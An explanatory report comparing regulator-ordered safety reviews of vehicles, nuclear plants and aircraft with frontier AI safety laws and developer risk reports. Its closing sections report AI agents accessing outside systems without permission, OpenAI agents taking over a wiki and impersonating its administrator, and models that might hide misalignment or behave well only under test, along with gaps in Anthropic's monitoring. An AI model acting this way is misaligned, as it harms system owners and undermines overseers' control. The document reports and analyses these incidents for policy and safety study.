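The carmakers' coalition chose and paid its own investigator, whereas the funders of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, do not choose who does the research. HEI has studied the health effects of vehicle emissions since 1980 with money from both EPA and carmakers, and the institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the funding from the two as typically balanced.

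Carmakers had a legal reason to take part because the Clean Air Act requires a company seeking a certificate for a new car to show that its emission controls do not create an unreasonable health risk. The companies needed research that EPA would believe, and EPA wanted the same research to be hard for them to dispute in court.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is meant to keep both of its funders from influencing the results. An independent board runs the institute. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, and the current chairman is Richard Meserve, according to the *2025 HEI Annual Report*. Funders can suggest topics, but a committee of scientists decides what to study and picks the researchers through open competition. A second committee, whose members had no part in choosing or supervising the project, reviews the final report and writes a commentary on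 its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the two together, whatever the result. HEI's funders therefore have none of the control that companies keep under most study orders.

The institute's best-known project, a reanalysis of the Six Cities study, tested whether this arrangement could settle a dispute. Harvard researchers published the study in 1993, after following 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, they found death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The difference was most closely linked to fine particles, and EPA relied on the study when it proposed strict new limits on them. Industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, and instead asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis.

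HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team, which had full access to the data, first checked a sample of the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates. It found a programming error that had left out about 1% of the follow-up time. Correcting the error raised the estimate from 26% to 28%. The team then tried other statistical models and added factors that the Harvard group had not considered, such as local economic conditions and climate. The link between fine particles and deaths generally held up, both in this study and in a larger American Cancer Society study that the team also reanalyzed.

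The reanalysis, published in 2000, repeated the original result and also found that the effect was stronger among people with less education and that, in the larger study, sulfur dioxide was also associated with deaths. It could not prove that particles caused the deaths, because people in polluted cities may differ from people elsewhere in ways that nobody measured. But it made accusations of error or manipulation much harder to sustain, which a reanalysis by Harvard or an industry group alone would probably not have done.

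Some critics were still dissatisfied because they could not examine the data. Members of Congress spent years demanding its release, and in January 2021 EPA adopted a rule that would have given less weight to studies with confidential data. A court threw the rule out within weeks. Other critics worry about the industry's share of HEI's funding. HEI's safeguards address the most direct kinds of influence, but an institute that needs both funders to renew their support may still avoid topics that would alienate one of them. Outsiders would find this difficult to detect because they would need to know which studies HEI chose not to do.

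Research that carmakers paid for alone went much worse. In 2014 a group funded by Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW had an American laboratory expose ten monkeys to diesel exhaust, hoping to show that modern diesels were clean. The Volkswagen Beetle used in the experiment had the cheating software, so the monkeys breathed cleaner exhaust than the car would have produced on the road.

Joint funding suits questions that matter to a whole industry, such as what exhaust does to the lungs. It is less useful for finding out what one company has hidden in its product, because HEI has no power to demand a company's data or software. HEI's income is also not guaranteed. EPA has made an award toward its research plan for 2025 to 2030, according to a grant record on HigherGov, but the carmakers' half depends on their willingness to pay.

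## Safety reviews of nuclear plants and aircraft fuel tanks

Most study orders concern a danger that a regulator already suspects, such as liver damage from a drug or metal particles from a hip implant. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a broader order, telling the operator of every nuclear power plant to search its own plant for ways a severe accident could start. In 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly told aircraft makers to search their fuel tank designs for anything that could cause an explosion. Nearly every company did the work, and both searches found hazards that nobody had listed.

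### How to search a nuclear plant for accidents

NRC had no particular fault in mind when it asked operators to examine their plants. According to its *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), NRC thought existing plants posed no undue risk, but earlier studies of individual plants had found weak points that were cheap to fix. The document was formally a request, but NRC issued it under a regulation that requires operators to answer under oath, so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a license. Operators had three years, and NRC estimated that each would need 8,100 hours of staff time, or about four people working for a year.

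Nearly all operators used probabilistic risk assessment, one of the methods the NRC accepted. An analyst starts with something that could go wrong, lists the safety systems that should respond, and estimates how often each would fail. Engineers call a chain of failures that damages the reactor core a sequence. The plant's core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all its sequences.

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years. Two diesel generators should then power the cooling pumps, but each fails one time in 20. If both fail, there is a nine in ten chance that staff restore power before the fuel overheats. Multiplying 1/20 by 1/20 by 1/20 by 1/10 gives one accident every 80,000 years on average.

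Now suppose that both generators draw on the same fuel tank, and bad fuel would stop both in one emergency out of 100. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 80, and the accident becomes five times as likely, at about once in 16,000 years. Testing each generator separately might reveal nothing wrong, but the analysis shows that a second fuel tank would remove most of the risk.

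The result also depends heavily on judgment. If analysts assume staff would restore power soon enough in only half of cases, the estimate for the same equipment becomes one accident in 3,200 years.

The NRC asked operators to have their own engineers do as much of the work as possible, so that what they learned would reach the plant's procedures and training. It also said in advance that if the results showed a plant was breaking existing rules, it would require changes, largely regardless of cost. It would recommend other improvements only if they made a substantial difference and were worth the money.

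The first round left out earthquakes, fires, storms and floods from outside the plant. NRC's *Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1991) added them. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, NRC made operators reassess the risks from earthquakes and floods.

### What the operators found

The NRC received 75 submissions covering 108 reactors, essentially the whole industry. The agency's 1997 summary, *Individual Plant Examination Program*, lists more than 500 improvements that operators had made or were considering. Many were new procedures, such as switching off less important equipment so that emergency batteries last longer. Others were equipment changes, such as extra sources of backup power. At the Surry plant in Virginia, the examination identified flooding from broken pipes in the turbine building as a leading threat to the core.

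The list does not show how much safer the plants became. A new page in a manual counts the same as a new generator, and some of the changes were only proposed. Only a minority of operators described any of their problems as a "vulnerability", partly because the NRC had never defined the word.

The methods were also uneven. Estimates of core damage frequency differed by more than a factor of 100 between plants. Some of the variation came from real differences in design, but some came from assumptions about how reliably staff would act or how quickly pump seals would leak without cooling. In 2000 David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, compared the Callaway plant in Missouri with Wolf Creek in Kansas, which has the same standard design. By these estimates, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway.

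NRC was poorly placed to resolve such differences. Operators sent in their results but kept the detailed documentation. NRC's reviewers mainly judged whether an operator's process could find vulnerabilities, and they stated in their reports that they had not validated the numbers.

Wrong numbers do limited harm when engineers use a model to find weak points, because they can learn even from a crude model that two generators share a fuel tank. The errors matter more when an operator uses the model to argue for looser rules. The NRC had encouraged that use in 1988, when it listed support for changes to a plant's operating limits among the benefits of risk assessment. The industry later adopted a common standard and had outside engineers review each plant's model.

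Better checking would still not cover hazards that the analysts leave out. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten nearly all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The plant's risk model did not include that kind of corrosion.

### Fuel tanks after TWA Flight 800

On July 17, 1996, the center fuel tank of a Boeing 747 exploded shortly after takeoff from New York, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) never established for certain what ignited the fuel vapor. FAA's *Boeing 747-100* describes the most likely scenario as a short circuit outside the tank combined with a hidden defect in the fuel gauge system inside it.

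Regulators had always assumed that the vapor in a fuel tank could burn, and they had relied on keeping out sparks and hot surfaces. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001) includes a special regulation, SFAR 88, that required manufacturers and companies that had modified fuel tanks to check whether their existing designs kept these out. Both groups also had to write maintenance and inspection instructions, which airlines then had to adopt.

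The maintenance instructions were essential to the order because faults can stay hidden for years. Suppose two faults would together cause a spark, and each occurs once in a million flight hours. If a mechanic never checks for the first fault during an airplane's 50,000-hour life, it will be present on average 2.5% of the time, and a spark will occur about once in 40 million hours. The FAA's usual standard for a catastrophic failure is once in a billion hours. Checking every 1,000 hours would reduce the rate to once in 2 billion hours.

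According to AviationPros' *No Fire in the Hole*, the rule applied to 6,971 airplanes from 12 manufacturers. Manufacturers had 18 months to comply and airlines had 36. The manufacturers completed their design reviews, but the maintenance instructions were late. In July 2004, five months before the airlines' deadline, the FAA postponed it by four years, to December 2008.

FAA's *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004) attributes the delay partly to the "unanticipated large number" of potential ignition sources that the reviews found, each of which could need its own maintenance task. Nobody had done this type of assessment before, and FAA accepted some of the blame because its guidance had been too vague about how to turn the results into maintenance programs.

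One manufacturer's earlier analysis had followed an accepted procedure but was badly wrong. The manufacturer had told FAA that an ignition source would develop in certain models less than once in a billion flight hours. When engineers applied the new review's stricter criteria to the same airplanes, they found about 80 new unsafe conditions, according to FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2005).

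The FAA acted on the findings through airworthiness directives, which legally require owners to inspect, repair or modify their airplanes. It issued more than 70 fuel tank directives in the nine years to 2005, according to an FAA statement carried by Aerospace News. By 2012 it had issued 283 since the accident, according to another statement on FlightAware. Some of these came from accidents and airlines' reports rather than the reviews. But the reviews clearly led to required changes, including electrical protection for fuel pumps and limits on the energy that wiring could carry into tanks.

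### Why FAA also acted against the vapor

New ignition sources kept appearing even after the reviews. FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) lists several that the manufacturers' analyses had missed. On the Airbus A320, lightning could cause sparks at the fuel gauge probes, and a badly installed screw could fall into a pump's electrical windings. A Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its center tank and the wheel well because a mechanic had left off a cover. Hot brakes in the wheel well could have ignited the fuel vapor. In a certification test, a pump designed to meet the new rules failed and produced an electrical arc.

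These cases showed that the reviews were incomplete, but not how incomplete. The FAA estimated that the reviews would prevent half of future explosions. The Air Transport Association, which represented airlines, said 90%, and Airbus said 75% to 90%. A lot of money depended on this estimate, because at the higher figures further measures would no longer be worth their cost.

The table applies these estimates to the most vulnerable airplanes, those with center tanks warmed by nearby equipment. The FAA estimated their original rate at one explosion per 100 million flight hours. The last column shows the effect of adding a system that makes the vapor nonflammable, which the FAA expected to prevent 95% of the remaining explosions.

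| Share of explosions the reviews prevent | Rate after the reviews | Rate with nonflammable vapor too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (FAA) | 1 in 200 million hours | 1 in 4 billion hours |
| 75% (Airbus, low end) | 1 in 400 million hours | 1 in 8 billion hours |
| 90% (Air Transport Association) | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1 in 20 billion hours |

The rate after the reviews falls to FAA's usual standard of one in a billion only if the airlines' figure is used. The Air Transport Association submitted no data to support that figure. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research center, studied the question and considered 50% reasonable and 75% too optimistic. FAA's figure was still a judgment, since there had been too few explosions to measure the reviews' effect directly.

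The NTSB had wanted the FAA to address the fuel vapor from the start. In December 1996 it recommended design changes such as filling the empty space in tanks with nitrogen, which keeps fuel from burning. It later called relying only on eliminating ignition sources "fundamentally flawed". Claims Journal (2005) reported that the NTSB's acting chairman complained in July 2005 that tanks were as flammable as in 1996.

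Cost explains much of the delay. In 1998 an advisory group that included industry representatives concluded that reducing flammability was impractical for existing airplanes. FAA researchers then developed a simpler system, which separates nitrogen from air that the airplane already compresses. By 2005 the FAA estimated that installing one would cost $140,000 to $225,000 per airplane.

In 2008 the FAA required airplanes to have either a system that makes fuel tank vapor less flammable or another way to keep burning vapor from destroying the airplane. The rule covered about 2,700 existing Airbus and Boeing airplanes and another 2,300 that the FAA expected airlines to buy. The earlier safety reviews had not made airplanes safe enough, and the FAA based much of its case for the more expensive fix on the hazards they had missed.

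### Why these orders went better than most

The nuclear and aircraft orders produced more than most drug and device orders, partly because the companies could not easily leave the market. A device maker can drop an implant with low sales, but a nuclear operator would have to close a plant worth billions. Aircraft makers need the trust of airlines that fly their existing models and may buy new ones. Regulators also had few enough companies to follow each one closely.

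The threat to a company's license or design approval probably mattered less than it seems. Grounding every Boeing 737 over a late report would hurt airlines and passengers, just as withdrawing a useful drug hurts patients. The FAA could also impose fines, a smaller penalty that was easier to use. Its *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2005) gives the maximum fine as $25,000 per violation per day, or about $9 million for a year's delay.

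FAA used fines, unlike FDA in the first decade after its 2007 law. Boeing missed a December 2010 deadline under the later vapor rule, delivering instructions for the 747 about 10 months late and for the 757 about 13 months late. FAA proposed a $13.6 million fine, and in 2015 Boeing settled this and other cases for $12 million.

A firm legal duty also seems to help. FAA's *Safety—A Shared Responsibility* (2005) says the agency had usually placed duties only on airlines, trusting manufacturers to supply the necessary data. The data sometimes came too late for airlines to comply. In one case involving thrust reversers, which help an airplane slow down after landing, some instructions took ten years. The FAA therefore decided to give manufacturers their own deadlines. Airbus replied that the voluntary system worked well, and Boeing blamed some delays on unrealistic schedules.

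The NRC and FAA could judge the companies' work because they employed engineers who understood the designs, and because both industries already used a shared method for analyzing chains of failures. The questions were also limited in scope. A manufacturer had to look for ignition sources in a fuel tank, not for every possible cause of a crash.

Two other differences from drug and device studies probably mattered at least as much. The first is that engineers could do most of the work from drawings, maintenance records and tests of parts. They did not have to recruit patients or wait years for a disease to progress, the source of many of the delays in medicine.

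The other difference is that the problems these reviews found were usually cheap to fix. In the earlier numerical example, a firm avoided testing mainly because a bad result would end sales. A nuclear operator that found a weak point could often fix it with a new procedure, and an aircraft maker could add a part and keep selling the airplane. When the FAA proposed requiring the more expensive vapor systems, Airbus and the Air Transport Association asked it to withdraw the rule. This suggests that the companies' cooperation depended partly on the cost of the fix. But two successful orders are too few to separate all these explanations.

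### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX failed despite having almost all the same advantages. Boeing was one of only two large makers of airliners, it needed the FAA's approval to sell the plane, and its engineers used an established method. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the airplane's nose was too high, and flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within a few seconds. It therefore rated the danger in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic", which allowed the software to rely on a single sensor.

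The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Pilots in the real emergencies had to work out what was wrong with several warnings going off at once. Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. A US House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this information.

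This resembles the error in the nuclear example, where a more optimistic guess about the staff made the plant look five times safer. It was also a known weakness in aircraft analysis. In a 2006 report, the NTSB had expressed concern that assessments of critical systems left out failures in how people and machines interact.

The FAA was less able to catch the error because it had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. Delegation is common in aviation because the FAA cannot employ enough specialists to check every part of every design. But these employees depended on Boeing for their jobs, and Boeing was trying to get the airplane to market quickly. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and an international panel of regulators later found that the FAA had not adequately understood the system.

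FAA's expertise did not guarantee a strong response to a known danger, either. After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. FAA had already told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for stopping unwanted nose-down movement, and it let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

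The MAX therefore shows that a few capable firms, a valuable approval and a shared method are not enough. The fuel tank reviews suggest that a second review, required by the regulator, was also needed. Before 2001, a manufacturer had used much the same kind of analysis to claim a one-in-a-billion risk, and the claim stood until the FAA made the company reexamine it under stricter criteria. Boeing's analysis of MCAS was not reexamined in this way until after people had died.

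Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One provision, covered in FAA's draft policy *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, requires companies seeking approval for large airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the agency. This addresses Boeing's withholding of information, but FAA still needs people who can recognize bad assumptions in what companies disclose.

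Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash, and FAA did not let it return to service for 20 months. Boeing could deliver almost no new MAX airplanes in that time, so it had a strong reason to complete the review that FAA demanded. That review also found bundles of wires close enough together that a short circuit could have moved the airplane's tail controls. Although the wiring had played no part in either crash, FAA required Boeing to separate the bundles before the airplanes flew again.

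## What frontier AI developers are required to study now

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers do not need a regulator's approval to release a new model in the United States or the European Union. Regulators therefore lack the leverage that a pending approval gave them over drug makers and Volkswagen.

A law can require an AI developer to publish a safety framework, to test its models and report the results, or to research an open question, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when it had a real chance to cause harm. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all require a framework and some assessment of risk. None of them imposes the heavier duty of answering a specified open question by a deadline, as the FDA does for drugs and the EPA does for chemicals.

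| Law | Who it covers | Risks to assess | Who checks | Maximum fine | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that use at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI, loss of control | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
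| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | A new state office; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | Much the same | A yearly outside auditor; state emergency agency; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Filing duty from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |
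| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that use at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model they offer in the EU | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control | European AI Office; outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three state laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states.

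The thresholds count the arithmetic operations used in training, which measure a model's size better than its danger. A developer that trained an equally capable model with less computing could escape the state laws altogether. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the states', and its regulators can also designate smaller models they consider risky, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

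### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model from theft. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model.

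The law does not specify which tests a developer must run or how good they have to be. It also does not require the developer to conclude that the risk is acceptable. A company could report that its model failed every test and still release it, as long as its framework allowed this.

The law has force because it makes a company's framework binding. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that California can fine a developer for failing to comply with the developer's own framework. The maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, so bad publicity is probably the greater threat.

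A company therefore has a reason to promise little. The state can check whether a company kept a promise like "we will not release a model that scores above 20% on this test", but a company can hardly break a promise to "take test results into account".

Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to supplement it. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, criticized the compliance framework as weaker and said it contained no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this criticism and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin also objected that the latest Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk.

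Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. That may well be true, but even a company that supports strict rules takes on legal risk when it makes more specific promises than its competitors do.

Internal use matters because a developer can run its newest model for months before the public sees it. SB 53 covers this period by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. Because this is a reporting duty, the summary will be superficial if the assessment is.

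### What counts as an incident

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls also counts, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

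In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from several developers accessed outside computer systems without permission. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's system. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

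In one case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. Some of them posted under the name of the site's administrator. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about the episode for many months before it became public. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so a definition of reportable incidents based mainly on injury would probably not have covered it. Yet regulators would need to know about such episodes to decide which questions developers should study.

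The incidents led California to go further. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards. Until those standards take effect, SB 53 remains the state's main requirement for frontier developers.

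### New York and the Illinois audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires a more detailed framework than California does and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. CSIS reports that an early version would have required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. The final versions of both laws require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but not to use them.

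Illinois kept the requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version printed before final passage, sets out how the audit works:

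- The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
- The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that it read them on the premises and restrict note-taking.
- The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departure, and assesses the company's internal controls.
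- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Illinois's rules are stronger than those in the other two states, but they only require the auditor to check whether the developer complied with the framework and publication duties. The auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe or whether the developer's tests could have found a danger, so a developer that promised only weak tests and ran them as promised could pass. Good laboratory practice rules have the same limitation.

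Another weak point is that an AI developer in Illinois chooses its own auditor. The auditor must be competent and have no conflict of interest, but one that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. In Takata's case, by contrast, the regulator had the final say over the choice of monitor.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the AI Office that it complies in some other way.

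The Code comes closer than any of the state laws to specifying what a sound evaluation needs. Kodama and Chen list its main conditions. Evaluators should have enough computing power, staff and documentation, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. When the assessment requires it, they should also get versions of the model without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. Independent evaluators should also test each new frontier model, unless the company can show that it is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one.

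It is also the only one of the four regimes that requires a finding that risk is acceptable. A signatory must set criteria in advance for each severe risk, apply them with a margin of safety, and continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. But the company writes the criteria and makes the judgment. The FDA's reviewers can disagree with a drug maker's conclusion before the drug goes on sale. The AI Office receives the company's report on the model, but the company does not need the office's consent to proceed.

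Part of the Code resembles a research duty. Signatories must do open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behavior and the limits of what a model can do. This is broader than a fixed test and similar to the FAA's fuel tank reviews. But the Code has no numerical safety target like the FAA's, so the AI Office would have difficulty proving that a company's testing was inadequate.

European regulators can impose stronger penalties than the states. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it will use them or be as reluctant as FDA to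 withdraw a widely used product.

### Federal testing and the June restrictions

No U.S. federal law requires frontier developers to study the safety of their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with the companies. CSIS reports that by June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The testing focuses on capabilities and national security.

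The advantage of these agreements over the state laws is that government staff do the testing. But a company that agrees to testing has not agreed to research why its model behaves as it does, or to delay the model's release if the results are bad. CAISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, as FDA did before 2007.

The White House briefly considered going further after Anthropic gave a small group access to its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe." Such an order would have reversed the burden of proof, much as the Takata order did. The order the White House issued in June only set up a voluntary program for giving the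 government early access to models.

On June 12, the government acted more forcefully, using an export control directive to block people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign countries and companies, and they can apply to foreigners living in the United States. They let the government restrict a model quickly, but they govern who may have the technology, so showing that a model is safe does not necessarily get a restriction lifted.

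Anthropic kept developing these models after the directive and released newer versions of both in November 2026, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The episode shows that the government can act against a particular model within weeks when it is worried enough. But the directive did not create a general duty to test, and companies don't know in advance what result would trigger a restriction.

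The administration has also opposed state regulation of AI. In a December 2025 executive order, it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to limit some federal funding to states with "onerous" laws. In late October 2026, proposals for a federal law to replace parts of the state rules were still only draft bills. For now, the binding American requirements come from states, and the federal government disputes their power to impose them.

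### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The laws specify little about the quality of a risk assessment, so it helps to look at what developers produce. Anthropic's reports are the best documented because the company has let outsiders review them. It published a pilot in October 2025 to practise for obligations it might face under its own policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

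By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's 186-page report by the security blog ai.rud.is. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of the classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It therefore changed its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for that period.

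The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are probably not hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It considers severe misalignment that affects everything a model does "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It is less certain about misalignment that appears only in particular situations, but expects it to do little harm. It expects monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of what remains.

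Anthropic relies on four kinds of evidence to rule out hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to behave badly, how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each has gaps. Earlier models, for example, may have been too weak to hide anything, and a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. Anthropic lists the second problem among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that a model's abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as it gets larger.

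### Why METR agreed, and why it was not reassured

On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

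This distinction matters because a model's abilities can change quickly. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned in a way nobody has noticed, a one in 1,000 chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that safeguards would stop it. The overall risk is one in 40,000. If a more capable successor has a one in ten chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and everything else stays the same, the risk rises to one in 400, even though the company's training and safeguards are as good as before. A conclusion that the risk is low because a model's abilities are limited may therefore not hold for the next model.

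To remain confident as models improve, a developer would need good evidence that the models are not misaligned or that its safeguards would work if they were. Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there was one. This criticism of the study's soundness applies even though its conclusion was probably right, because a method that can't detect high risk gives the same result whether the risk is high or low.

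METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. SB 53 and the Illinois law both let developers redact what they publish in order to protect trade secrets or security. In this case, the examples Anthropic withheld would have made readers more worried.

METR described the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and did not examine the underlying data or systems, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning better than its facts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise reviewed operators' safety studies without validating the numbers. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it or redact anything, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic commented. The verdict was harsh, so the veto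 probably did not soften the review much.

### Failures that the company's own checks missed

Separate incidents support METR's doubts about monitoring. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly.

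The search missed a fourth case, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found it in August because it was gathering records that METR, an outside group, had asked for. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious. This later search was thorough, although the company's own model did much of the reading.

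These cases show that a company can overlook a serious incident for about seven months in tests it commissioned to measure danger. The models had been told that the targets were simulated, so their actions do not show that they were trying to do harm.

### Closer access, with more redactions

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. On October 15, 2026, it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team could, and that they had company hardware and office space. Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish about risk.

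The new arrangement produced its first results on November 5, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can no longer manage it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report. Such a revision may well improve a threshold, but it also gives a company the opportunity to choose a standard it can meet, as a drug maker can by changing the main outcome of a trial.

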